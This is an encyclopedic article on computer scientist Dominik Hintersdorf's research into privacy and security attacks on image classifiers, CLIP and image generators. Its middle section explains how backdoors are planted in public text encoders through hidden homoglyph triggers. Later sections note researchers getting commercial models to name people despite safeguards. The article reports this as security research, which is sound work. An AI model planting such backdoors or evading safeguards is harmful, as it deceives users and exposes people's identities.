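# Dominik Hintersdorf: career and research on the privacy and security of machine learning

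## Career, affiliations and publications

Dominik Hintersdorf is a computer scientist in Darmstadt, Germany, who works on the privacy and security of machine learning. Hintersdorf is a senior research scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt). Most of Hintersdorf's papers concern models that classify images, match images with text or generate images from text. The recurring question is how much an outsider can find out about a finished model's training data.

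Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2024) write in *Abschlussbericht*, the final report on a research grant, that it is a mistake, and a risky one when the data are faces, to believe training data are safe because a finished model contains only numerical weights and no pictures. Hintersdorf's website gives medical records and personal images as examples of sensitive training data. Image generators also raise the problem of consent. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues point out in *Finding NeMo* (2024) that developers usually scrape training pictures from the internet without asking the people who made them.

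### Education and posts

Hintersdorf's whole career has been in Darmstadt. According to the timeline on Hintersdorf's staff page, Hintersdorf studied computer science at TU Darmstadt for a bachelor's degree (2015–2018) and a master's (2018–2020), then did doctoral work in the university's Machine Learning Lab from 2021 to 2025. Hintersdorf joined DFKI as a research scientist in 2024, before completing the doctorate, and has held the senior post there and the present research post at the university since 2025.

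Hintersdorf defended the doctoral thesis "Understanding and Mitigating Privacy Risks in Vision and Multi-Modal Models" on 2 July 2025. A multi-modal model handles more than one kind of data, here pictures and text. The title matches the published work, which began with image classifiers and moved to models that connect images with language.

According to Hintersdorf's website, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, named Hintersdorf a top reviewer in October 2025, and the town of Hameln invited Hintersdorf to speak at its AI week that year. The talk was for a general audience, and its German title in the programme, zedita's *KI-Woche* (2025), translates as "From prejudice to responsibility: how we recognise and limit risks in AI systems". The announced subject was how bias gets into training data and leads to discriminatory or unsafe results, and how safety and governance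 measures can contain it. This is broader than the subject of the thesis and closer to some of the papers on image generators that Hintersdorf co-wrote with others in the lab.

### Institutions, collaborators and funding

The institutions listed on Hintersdorf's papers are linked through Kristian Kersting, the professor who heads the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab at TU Darmstadt, where Hintersdorf took the doctorate. Kersting won the first German AI Award in 2019, according to TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr. Kristian Kersting*, and co-directs the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence (hessian.AI), according to KI-Campus' *Prof. Dr. Kristian Kersting*. Kersting's papers with Hintersdorf also list a DFKI affiliation. DFKI is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988, with sites in several German cities, including Darmstadt, according to DFKI's *How AI orients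 to the real world*. Hintersdorf works in DFKI's research department for Foundations of Systems AI (SAINT).

Hintersdorf's employers are the university lab and DFKI, while the connection to hessian.AI seems to be through colleagues. Only Kersting lists hessian.AI as an affiliation in *Finding NeMo* and in *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2024), a survey of the risks of building on openly available models. Patrick Schramowski, another Darmstadt co-author, also lists it in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022).

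Lukas Struppek is by far Hintersdorf's closest collaborator, and their careers ran in parallel. Struppek studied industrial engineering in Karlsruhe, joined Kersting's lab as a doctoral student in 2021 and started at DFKI's SAINT department in 2024. His thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, overlaps with Hintersdorf's on memorization but also covers backdoors and the scanning of images on users' devices. Struppek later moved to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and the two have continued to publish together.

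From 2024, Hintersdorf also published with a second group, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. Franziska Boenisch, who researches privacy-preserving and trustworthy machine learning, has been on the tenure-track faculty there since September 2023 and co-leads its SprintML Lab, according to Boenisch's *CV*. Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic, also of CISPA, co-wrote both papers on how image generators memorize training images. Antoni Kowalczuk of CISPA is the first author of the second paper.

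Much of Hintersdorf's doctoral work was funded by KISTRA, a policing project that ran from July 2020 to December 2023. Its name is a German acronym for the use of AI in the early detection of crimes. TU Darmstadt's part, under grant 13N15343, was called "Secure Deep Image Processing". According to the final report, police may in certain cases have to train models on sensitive data, so someone should first establish how much of that data an attacker could recover. The grant mainly paid for staff and conference travel. The Darmstadt team developed one of its attacks with ZITiS, the federal office that supplies German security agencies with information technology. The team planned to share its findings with ZITiS and the Federal Criminal Police Office, and had no plans for commercial use.

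In a final report to a funder, Hintersdorf and colleagues write that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security cited part of their research in its report on the opportunities and risks of generative AI.

### Main publications

The KISTRA report ends with a list of thirteen papers, and Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting co-wrote all of them. Struppek is first author of seven and Hintersdorf of five. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior scientist, so the order roughly indicates who led each paper. Hintersdorf led the papers on whether a model's training data included a given record or person. Struppek led those on reconstructing training data and on planting backdoors. The division is loose, since one of Hintersdorf's five is about using a backdoor to remove information.

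The table leaves out workshop papers and preprints that were not later published at a conference or in a journal. Most of its details up to early 2024 come from the KISTRA list and the entry *Dominik Hintersdorf* in dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science. Later details come from Hintersdorf's website and the papers themselves. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading machine-learning conferences. IJCAI and ECAI cover AI in general, ICCV covers computer vision, and FAccT covers fairness and accountability. AISoLA is a meeting on AI and software reliability, and JAIR is a journal.

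| Year | Paper | Venue | Hintersdorf's position | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks | IJCAI | First of three | Why a common privacy test raises many false alarms |
| 2022 | Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing | FAccT | Second of four | Fooling systems that fingerprint known illegal images |
| 2022 | Plug & Play Attacks | ICML | Second of five | Reconstructing faces from a classifier |
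| 2023 | Rickrolling the Artist | ICCV | Second of three | Backdoors in image generators |
| 2023 | Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs | JAIR | Second of six | Look-alike foreign letters that change generated images |
| 2023 | SEGA | NeurIPS | Third of six | Steering the content of generated images |
| 2024 | Be Careful What You Smooth For | ICLR | Second of three | A training setting that can expose or protect data |
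| 2024 | Does CLIP Know My Face? | JAIR | First of six | Testing whether a person is in the training data |
| 2024 | Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors | ECAI | First of four | Removing names and faces from CLIP |
| 2024 | Balancing Transparency and Risk | AISoLA | Joint first of three | Survey of risks in open models |
| 2024 | Finding NeMo | NeurIPS | Joint first of five | Neurons linked to copied training images |
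| 2026 | Finding DoRI | ICML | Joint first of six, named second | Evidence against storage in a few neurons |

Several of these papers changed their titles or subtitles before publication. The IJCAI paper first appeared as a preprint in November 2021, titled "Do Not Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks". The CLIP paper began in September 2022 as "CLIPping Privacy" and was published in volume 80 of JAIR two years later. The paper on look-alike letters also appeared as a preprint in September 2022, titled "The Biased Artist". *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) stated its conclusion in its subtitle, "Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Is Not Local". The subtitle of the conference version, *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), describes the method instead: "Discovery of Retained Images in Diffusion Models". Hintersdorf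 still has the same two affiliations as Kersting on that version, which suggests no change of post since 2025.

### Ideas behind the papers

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular data point was used to train a model. The KISTRA report illustrates the harm with a hospital that trains a model on its patients' records. An attacker who already has someone's record and can show that it was in the training data learns that this person was a patient there, and perhaps also what illness they had. A classifier gives each possible label a confidence score, and the simplest attacks rely on the top score, which tends to be higher for training examples than for new ones.

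The attacker still has to choose a threshold score above which an example counts as a training member. The usual method is to train a "shadow model", a stand-in for the target, on similar data. Since the attacker knows which examples went into the shadow model, they can use its scores on members and non-members to set the threshold, then apply the same threshold to the target. The results are described by the true-positive rate, which is the share of training members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it flags wrongly. Both matter, because a test that catches every member is of little use if it also flags half of the non-members.

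CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a model that scores how well a text matches an image. It has two parts. An image encoder f turns a picture x into a list of numbers, and a text encoder g turns a caption t into a list of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

s(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

The score approaches 1 as the lists come to point in the same direction. Training uses batches of N pictures with their N captions. It raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers the scores of the rest of the N² possible pairings. The pairs come from the web. LAION-400M, one of the public LAION datasets that Hintersdorf used, has 400 million of them.

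A trained CLIP model can label a picture without having learned a fixed set of labels. The user writes candidate captions and takes the one with the highest score. These captions can include people's names, and Hintersdorf's identity inference attack (IDIA) uses this to test whether any data of a particular person was used to train an image-text model. Membership inference tests only whether one exact photograph was used, but the person in it usually cares more about whether the developers used any pictures of them at all.

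A diffusion model generates images. During training, the developers take a picture, mix in random noise ε, and have a network predict that noise from the spoiled picture x_t, the noise level t and a text embedding y, which is the list of numbers into which a text encoder turns the caption. Training reduces the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with the user's prompt as the guide. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, took their text encoder straight from CLIP. This helps to explain how a group that worked on CLIP came to work on image generators too, since a change to the text encoder also changes the pictures.

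Ordinarily, the same prompt gives a different picture for each new sample of starting noise. For certain prompts, however, the picture hardly varies because the model has memorized something from its training set. Researchers distinguish verbatim memorization, where the model reliably reproduces a training image almost pixel for pixel, from template memorization, where it reproduces only part of the image, such as the layout or background. Verbatim memorization is a more direct leak than membership inference because the prompt produces the training image itself, whereas a membership test only indicates whether an image the attacker already has was used in training. Verbatim copies also raise a copyright problem, which is why Hintersdorf and colleagues speak of intellectual property as well as privacy.

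A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a single unusual character in a prompt. The trigger might make an image generator produce violent pictures or propaganda that the user never requested. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the model works normally when the trigger is absent. According to the KISTRA report, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a ready-made text encoder within minutes without impairing its normal performance. This is a real danger because so many developers download their encoders from strangers. Hintersdorf later used the same mechanism protectively, making a person's name the trigger so that the encoder gives it the meaning of a neutral term such as "person".

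## Early work with Lukas Struppek on attacks against image models, 2021 to 2023

### False alarms in membership inference

*To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2021) was one of the first papers that Hintersdorf and Struppek wrote together. It argued that researchers had overrated a well-known privacy attack, membership inference based on a classifier's confidence scores. Hintersdorf and Struppek are equal first authors.

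These attacks treat high confidence as a sign of membership, and Hintersdorf and his co-authors tried three versions. One checks only the top score. Another uses the entropy of all the scores, which is low when one label gets nearly all the probability. The third feeds the three highest scores to a small neural network. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the target's design and training procedure and could train a shadow model on data from the same source.

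Modern networks are overconfident and often give a score close to 1 to a wrong answer, or to a picture that shows nothing they were built to recognise. In a model that distinguishes 120 dog breeds, the non-members that the top-score attack wrongly flagged had an average top score of 0.9985, while those it correctly left unflagged averaged 0.758. Most members also score close to 1, so no threshold separates members from non-members well.

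The authors also proved that for one common type of network an attacker's test can fail on almost any picture. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and compute a linear function in each. Multiplying a picture x by a large number δ pushes it into an outer region that extends to infinity, where the gaps between the raw scores of the labels keep growing with δ. The top score therefore approaches certainty:

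max_i f(δx)_i → 1 as δ → ∞

where f(x)_i is the score for label i. Once the multiplier is large enough, the attack will call the picture a member. Real photographs have a limited range of pixel values, so this says little about practical attacks, and the experiments matter more.

The table shows how often the top-score attack wrongly flagged different kinds of pictures as training data. The target was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on 12,500 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attack correctly identified 92.32% of the true members.

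| Pictures, none of them from the training set | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs | 44.76% |
| Artificial pictures made to resemble CIFAR-10 | 51.64% |
| Photographs of similar objects from another collection | 32.68% |
| Cat faces | 44.92% |
| House numbers | 6.32% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with the pixels shuffled | 58.44% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with pixel values multiplied by 255 | 99.84% |

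On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the false-positive rate ranged from about 45% to 60% across three networks and three attacks. For the dog-breed model it was 39% to 41%. One of the CIFAR-10 networks does not use ReLU units and did no better, so the problem is not limited to the ReLU networks covered by the theorem. The artificial pictures are perhaps the biggest problem for the attacker, because they look like the training data and an image generator can produce an endless supply of them. An attacker might be able to screen out house numbers or shuffled pixels, which are obviously unlike the training data.

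Even these figures flatter the attack, because half of the pictures in the main test were members. In that mix, about 67% of the flagged pictures really came from the training set. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are members, the share of positive results that are correct is

p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose an investigator has 10,000 photographs and the developers trained on 100 of them. The attack on the ResNet-18 would correctly flag about 92 of the 100. It would also flag about 4,430 of the other 9,900, so only about 2% of its positive results would be right. A false-positive rate of 5% sounds modest, but it would still produce 495 false alarms, and only about one positive in six would be correct. To make a positive result more likely right than wrong, the rate would have to fall below 1%. This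 matters because the authors had in mind people who want to prove in court that a company trained on their data without permission.

Hintersdorf and colleagues then asked what happens when developers fix the overconfidence. A well-calibrated model's scores match its accuracy, so answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The main remedy they tried was label smoothing, which trains the model on slightly softened labels instead of all-or-nothing ones. In the dog-breed model, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25.09% to 5.80%. It also cut the top-score attack's false-positive rate from 38.97% to 24.00%, while the true-positive rate fell only slightly, from 83.97% to 81.83%. On CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate fell from 44.76% to 24.04%, and the attack caught slightly more members. They concluded that calibration involves a trade-off, because it removes some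 of the protection that overconfidence gives the training data.

The extra leakage seems to come from label smoothing in particular, which is a narrower finding than a problem with calibration in general. The researchers also tried a Laplace approximation, which accounts for uncertainty about the weights in the network's last layer. It calibrated the dog-breed model as well as label smoothing did, with a gap of 5.63%, yet the attack performed almost the same as before. On CIFAR-10 it reduced false alarms but also cut the share of members the attack caught to 63.92%. The paper's suggestion that there may be no meaningful membership inference attack also goes beyond the evidence, since the researchers tested only attacks that use confidence scores and expected other kinds to behave similarly.

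### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

In model inversion, an attacker who has only a trained classifier, such as a stolen face-recognition model, tries to work out what the people it recognises look like. Unlike membership inference, this doesn't require a picture to test. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022), by Struppek as first author with Hintersdorf and colleagues, made model inversion much more practical.

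The attack uses an image generator that can already produce realistic faces. It turns a list of random numbers into a face, runs the classifier on it and adjusts the numbers to raise the score for the target person. Earlier attacks worked in a similar way but usually tied the generator to one classifier. They also tended to stall, because the usual training signal fades as the score nears 1, even if the face still looks nothing like the target. Struppek and colleagues replaced that signal with one that stays strong at high scores. They also varied the picture at random during the search, and at the end kept only the faces whose scores stayed high under further random cropping, to remove images that score well without resembling anyone.

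Struppek and colleagues compared the methods on a classifier trained on photographs of actors and actresses. To judge the results, they trained a separate network on the same photographs. It recognised the intended person in 88.46% of the new attack's pictures, against 61.63% for the best earlier method. The attack also worked in part with a generator trained on faces from works of art, although accuracy on a second, larger set of celebrities then fell to between 31% and 40%. The pictures show a person's characteristic features and are not copies of the training photographs. Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs measures that involve human viewers.

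Label smoothing turned out to matter here too. In ordinary training the label is a list y with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Smoothing with strength α over C classes replaces it with

(1 − α) · y + α / C

With three classes and α = 0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With α = −0.3, it becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalises any confidence in the wrong classes. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting attacked classifiers trained in each way in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), another paper that Struppek led. On the larger celebrity set, ordinary smoothing raised the attack's accuracy from 81.8% to 92.9%. Slightly negative smoothing cut it to 26.4%, while the classifier's accuracy dropped only from 87.1% to 83.6%. With the strongest existing defence they compared, the attack's accuracy was still 63.7% and the classifier lost more accuracy.

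The explanation fits the earlier paper. Ordinary smoothing groups each person's pictures tightly inside the network and separates them from everyone else's, which gives the attacker a clearer target. With negative smoothing the groups overlap, and the direction of improvement keeps changing during the attacker's search. Struppek and colleagues accept that negative smoothing makes calibration worse. They also leave open whether an attacker who knew about the defence could redesign the attack to get around it, so the low figures only show how well it resists existing attacks.

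### Apple's NeuralHash

In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a system meant to find known images of child sexual abuse on users' devices before the images reached iCloud. It reduces each picture to a short digital fingerprint, which Apple planned to compare with a database of fingerprints of illegal images. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) found that deliberate manipulation could make the system miss illegal images or wrongly implicate innocent users. The fingerprints also revealed some information about what the pictures showed.

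Struppek and Hintersdorf were again equal first authors. They and their colleagues supported the aim of catching offenders but took an unusually firm position on policy, arguing that companies should not install such systems on people's devices in their current form. Their reasons were partly technical, but they also worried that whoever controls the database could extend it to political or other lawful content without users being able to notice.

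### Look-alike letters and tampered text encoders

The pair's work on image generators began with homoglyphs, characters that look almost identical but that computers store as different characters, such as the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic o. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) found that replacing a single letter in a prompt with a homoglyph could introduce cultural stereotypes into the images. When they replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek A, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced cities in a traditional Greek style. Stable Diffusion behaved similarly, though the effect was sometimes weaker.

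Struppek led this study, which traced the effect to the text encoder. In tests of five non-Latin scripts, CLIP's encoder associated characters from each script with the matching culture, while an encoder trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association. Struppek and colleagues largely removed the effect by briefly retraining CLIP's encoder to treat five look-alike characters as ordinary letters.

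*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), which Struppek also led, is based on the idea that an attacker might deliberately make a character change a picture, as a stray one can by accident. The title refers to a prank in which people follow a link and unexpectedly get a Rick Astley music video. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for boats on a lake, but a Cyrillic o in the prompt produces pictures of Astley instead.

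The attacker in this scenario downloads a public text encoder, tampers with it and republishes it, perhaps at an address almost identical to the original's. The victim then uses it in an image generator. The attacker needs no access to the generator or to the encoder's original training data. The trigger must also appear in a prompt, and the authors suggest that a malicious tool for improving prompts could insert it unnoticed.

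To plant the backdoor, Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of the encoder, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that they train. For ordinary prompts, the student learns to produce nearly the same text embedding as the teacher. For prompts that contain the trigger, it learns to produce the embedding that the teacher gives to a different text chosen by the attacker. The generator then draws what that hidden text describes, as if the user had typed it. In a variant, the trigger only adds an attribute, such as a painting style, and leaves the main subject unchanged.

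The first requirement keeps the tampering hidden. When the researchers dropped it, the encoder became useless for normal work, which any user would have noticed. The trigger can be almost anything, including an emoji, a word or a name. The researchers mostly used look-alike letters because they are hard to spot. Greek, Korean and Armenian versions of o worked as well as the Cyrillic one.

With one backdoor, pictures from triggered prompts matched the hidden text about as well as pictures a clean system made directly from that text. Performance on ordinary prompts changed little. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better, rose from 17.05 to 17.54. CLIP's accuracy at labeling photographs fell from 69.82% to 69.24% when it used the backdoored encoder. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor, and an encoder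 with 32 backdoors still worked.

The attack sometimes left parts of the user's original request intact, and added attributes did not always appear on well-known faces. The researchers tested only Stable Diffusion with CLIP's encoder, though they expected other systems to be just as vulnerable. A filter that detects foreign letters would catch some triggers but not emojis or ordinary words, and they left better defences to future work. They also showed that the same method can make an encoder ignore words linked to nudity.

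### The case for open models

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting support the open release of models, even though they had shown how easily an attacker can tamper with a public encoder. *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, first posted in August 2023, is the clearest statement of their view.

Hintersdorf and colleagues first warn that anyone who has a model's weights can study it closely, which makes model inversion and membership inference easier. The weights can keep leaking personal information after the original data has disappeared from the web. An attacker can also use a downloaded copy to prepare misleading inputs for a product built on the same model. Backdoors are hard to find, especially since many publishers release models without their training data. Licences and privacy rules can also cause problems.

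But outside researchers can also examine an open model, report its flaws and help fix them. Users can adapt the model to their security needs, and because it is already trained, they need less data of their own, which puts less private information at risk. Open models also speed up research, including research on defences. People could even use privacy attacks to show that a company trained a model on their pictures without permission. For large language models and image generators in particular, Hintersdorf and his co-authors "firmly believe that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks".

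Publishing the weights of a classifier trained on private faces is still a privacy risk. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) still uses Plug & Play Attacks as a test, alongside a newer method, with a face generator that was not trained on pictures of the people under attack. This risk does not count much against the authors' conclusion, which they state most firmly for large models that learn mostly from public web data.

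Their own earlier results weaken their case for openness on two points. They present inspection by outsiders as a major benefit, but *Rickrolling the Artist* had shown that a tampered encoder can pass ordinary tests almost perfectly, so access to the weights lets outsiders look for a backdoor but gives little assurance that they will find it. They also suggest using membership inference to prove that copyrighted pictures were used unlawfully, but they do not discuss the false alarms that had led them to call such attacks unreliable.

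A larger omission is the misuse of capable open models that work as their makers intended, for example to write malicious software. Hintersdorf and colleagues weigh attacks on models and the harm these do to users and to people in the training data. A reader could accept every item on both of their lists and still oppose the release of a particular model because people might misuse it.

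## Testing what CLIP knows about a person, and removing it, 2022 to 2025

### The identity inference attack

People who suspect that a company trained a model on pictures of them rarely know which pictures it used, so membership inference doesn't help them much. An identity inference attack needs only the person's name and some photographs of them, which don't have to come from the training data. If CLIP keeps matching the face with the right name from a long list, it has probably learned the connection from captioned pictures of that person.

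In the first version of the attack, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2022), in *CLIPping Privacy*, counted the photographs for which CLIP chose the right name. They treated the person as a training member if the share passed a threshold, such as one half. The journal version, *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, has three more authors and a procedure that also varies the wording of the captions:

1. The attacker collects up to 30 photographs of the person and a list of 1,000 names that includes the real one. The others are random combinations of common American first names and surnames.
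2. The attacker puts each name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of X", "actor X" and "X at a gala".
3. For each photograph and template, CLIP scores all 1,000 captions. The name in the top-scoring caption gets that photograph's vote.
4. Within each template, the name with the most votes wins.
5. If the real name wins in at least one template, the attacker concludes that the training data included captioned pictures of the person.

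In symbols, let Z be the list of names, x_m the m-th photograph and p_n(z) the caption made by putting the name z into template n. With s as CLIP's matching score, the vote is

ẑ_{m,n} = argmax_{z ∈ Z} s(x_m, p_n(z))

If z*_n is the most common vote in template n, the attack score is the number of templates that the real name wins:

S = Σ_n 1[z*_n = z_real]

The result is positive if S ≥ τ, and the authors set τ = 1. The attacker does not need access to the model's weights, but a full run on 30 photographs requires 630,000 scores.

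The authors argue that accidental matches are very unlikely, because a random guess is right for one photograph with probability 1/1000 and for all k photographs with probability (1/1000)^k. This calculation assumes that the photographs are independent, but they all show the same face. If something about the face leads CLIP to choose a certain name, it will probably do so in most of the pictures. It is safer to treat each template's winner as a single random draw. With 21 templates, the chance that the real name wins at least once by accident is then up to 2.1%.

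### Results on two training sets

The first experiment used three CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a dataset whose captions anyone can search. Hintersdorf and his co-authors searched for 507 celebrities, mostly actors, and found all of them. To find people who were not in the dataset, they added 18 European actors who seemed unlikely to appear on English-language websites, but only eight of them were missing. After excluding anyone who appeared 300 times or more, they had 144 people who were in the dataset and 8 who were not.

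For the second experiment, they trained their own models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose captions have "actor" or a similar word in place of a name. They picked 200 celebrities whose faces were rare or absent in the set, added captioned pictures of 100, and left out the other 100. The table gives the results with 30 attack photographs per person and, for Conceptual Captions, 75 training pictures per member.

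| Training data | Image encoder | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | 69.10% | 0% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 76.72% | 0% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 80.62% | 0% |
| Conceptual Captions | ResNet-50 | 96.35% | 1.75% |
| Conceptual Captions | ResNet-50x4 | 95.55% | 1.50% |
| Conceptual Captions | ViT-B/32 | 96.60% | 0.80% |

The zeros for LAION-400M look impressive but mean little, because there were so few non-members. If the true false-positive rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors among eight people is (1 − q)^8. This stays above 5% until q reaches

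1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

So at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 31%. (The paper's detailed results count seven non-members instead of eight, which would raise the limit to 35%.)

The Conceptual Captions experiment gives much better evidence because the researchers themselves decided who went into the training data. With one or two errors among 100 people, the true error rate could still be about 5% or 6%, but the difference between the two groups is so large that the added pictures must be the cause. The attack also worked with surprisingly few pictures. With ten pictures per person among 2.8 million, the attack on the ViT-B/32 model found about two-thirds of the members. With a single picture it still found 24.9%, far more than accidental matches would produce. On LAION-400M, the attack on the largest model found about three in five people with between 25 and 50 pictures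 among 400 million.

The attacker doesn't need many photographs either. The benefit of using more levelled off after about 20 on Conceptual Captions, and the choice of photographs made almost no difference. But all the subjects were public figures, partly because the researchers did not want to test private people without their consent. Several templates, such as "a photo of the celebrity X", would suit private people less well.

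### A larger retest

At the ICCV conference in 2025, Webster and Furon of the French institute Inria presented *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, which reported a test with far more non-members. They used photographs of about 8,000 people and CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, which has roughly two billion pairs. About 7,000 of the people counted as members because their names appeared in more than ten captions, and about 1,000 served as non-members. Roughly a quarter of the people were non-white, whereas Webster and Furon counted only 46 non-white people in the main collection that Hintersdorf's team had used.

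They set the required share of winning templates so that only 1% of non-members were wrongly flagged as members. The original attack found 45% to 55% of the members, depending on the model. With false alarms limited to 0.25%, it found only 14% to 21%. These lower figures are rough, since 0.25% of 1,000 people is two or three, so one chance match would change them. The attack clearly works on a large and varied group, but it misses most members when false alarms have to be very rare.

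Webster and Furon think part of the problem is a list of names that doesn't fit the face. Suppose the photographs show a Japanese woman and hers is the only Japanese name among 1,000. CLIP may choose it because it suits her appearance, even if its training data included no picture of her. Hintersdorf's team had recognized this risk and suggested using names culturally similar to the real one, but their own list came from American name statistics. When Webster and Furon replaced it with about a million names of living people from English Wikipedia, the attack found 25% to 36% of members at the 0.25% rate, using only ten photographs of each person. At the 1% rate the gain was smaller, and the attack did slightly worse on one of the four models.

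The attacker in the original test already knows a person's name and wants to confirm that the person was in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues had warned that someone might use a similar method to put a name to an unknown face, and Webster and Furon also showed that this works. Their program counts CLIP's votes over the whole list of names and accepts the top name only if it is well ahead of the runner-up, because wrong answers usually came from close votes between people who shared a first name or surname. Using the most vulnerable model and all the available photographs, often several hundred per person, it named about a third of the people, and 99.5% of the names it gave were right. With ten photographs it named about 19% at the same precision.

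Webster and Furon also found names in two ways that didn't need a ready-made list. First, they trained a language model to write captions that CLIP scored highly for the photographs. This produced the right name for 9% to 13% of the people. Second, they got commercial image-and-text models to suggest names from one photograph, although the makers of some of these models try to prevent this. GPT-4o's suggestions included the right name for 53% of people. Many of its other suggestions were made up, so the researchers needed CLIP to sort them. At 95% precision, the combined method identified 22% of people.

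The DataComp project blurred faces in its training pictures for privacy, but this gave less protection than its developers had hoped. Webster and Furon attacked DataComp's models and, at 95% precision, could still name 36% of the people from one of them. When they cropped the photographs tightly to the face, the share fell to 2%, so the model seems to have relied heavily on hair, clothing or other surroundings, which can remain visible when only the face is blurred.

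### Capability, privacy and data-protection law

Hintersdorf and his co-authors suspect a trade-off between what a model can do and how well it protects the people in its training data. Developers improve models largely by adding data, and a model that can answer more questions can also answer more questions about private individuals. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* states that its experiments do not settle the matter, and the evidence is mixed. On LAION-400M the attack found more members in larger models, but on Conceptual Captions model size made no visible difference. Webster and Furon found no clear relationship between a model's size and how many names they could extract, and at their strictest setting the smallest LAION-2B model leaked more than some of the largest. The trade-off may still hold for the amount of training data, which none of these comparisons isolates.

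The authors say that developers of models such as CLIP, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E do not consider user privacy, and doubt that scraping personal data from the web without people's knowledge complies with privacy law. Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. The authors expect such requests to achieve little in practice, because someone would have to search an enormous, unlabelled collection and check the results by hand.

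They propose instead that people run the identity inference attack themselves, and they put a public demonstration online for this purpose. They suggest that someone with a positive result could demand that the company delete their data and leave it out of future training, and could also use the result as evidence in court. They point out that regulators have already acted against companies over training data. Several countries fined Clearview AI for collecting faces from the web, and the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete models it had trained on users' pictures.

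The test can also harm the people it is meant to help, because it could reveal that someone's data is in a sensitive dataset, which may be private information. Hintersdorf and his co-authors accept this but argue that publishing the attack is still worthwhile because it starts a discussion and gives researchers a way to measure privacy leakage.

### The test as evidence

A court would want to know the test's false positive rate, which is the chance of a positive result if the developer had trained the same model without the disputed data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model. An outsider would have to retrain the model many times, usually without knowing the rest of the training data or how the developer used it.

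Researchers usually measure errors on known non-members instead, but these tend to differ from members in other ways. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the identity inference attack, but their argument covers whole collections of data as well as single items. It applies well to the LAION experiments, because someone whose name is missing from 400 million captions is probably less famous than someone whose name is there. The Conceptual Captions experiment mostly avoids this problem, but its error rate is for small models that the researchers trained themselves and may not hold for other people's models.

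Zhang and colleagues do accept one kind of ranking test. Suppose a publisher adds a random number to an article before posting it, and later asks how highly a model ranks that number among all the numbers the publisher could have drawn. If the model never saw the number, it has no reason to prefer it. The chance that it ranks among the top k of |X| possibilities is then at most

FPR ≤ k / |X|

whatever the model is like. The identity inference attack has almost the same form, because the real name has to come first among 1,000. What it lacks is the random draw. Parents don't choose names by lottery, and a name carries information about sex, age and origin that CLIP can also read from a face. This is the weakness that Webster and Furon found in practice. A better-matched list reduces it, but nobody can be sure that a list matches in every respect that CLIP picks up.

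One could fix the test for future pictures by posting them under an invented name drawn at random from a list of 1,000. With a single template chosen in advance, the false-positive rate would be at most 0.1%. This would not help someone whose pictures are already online under their real name.

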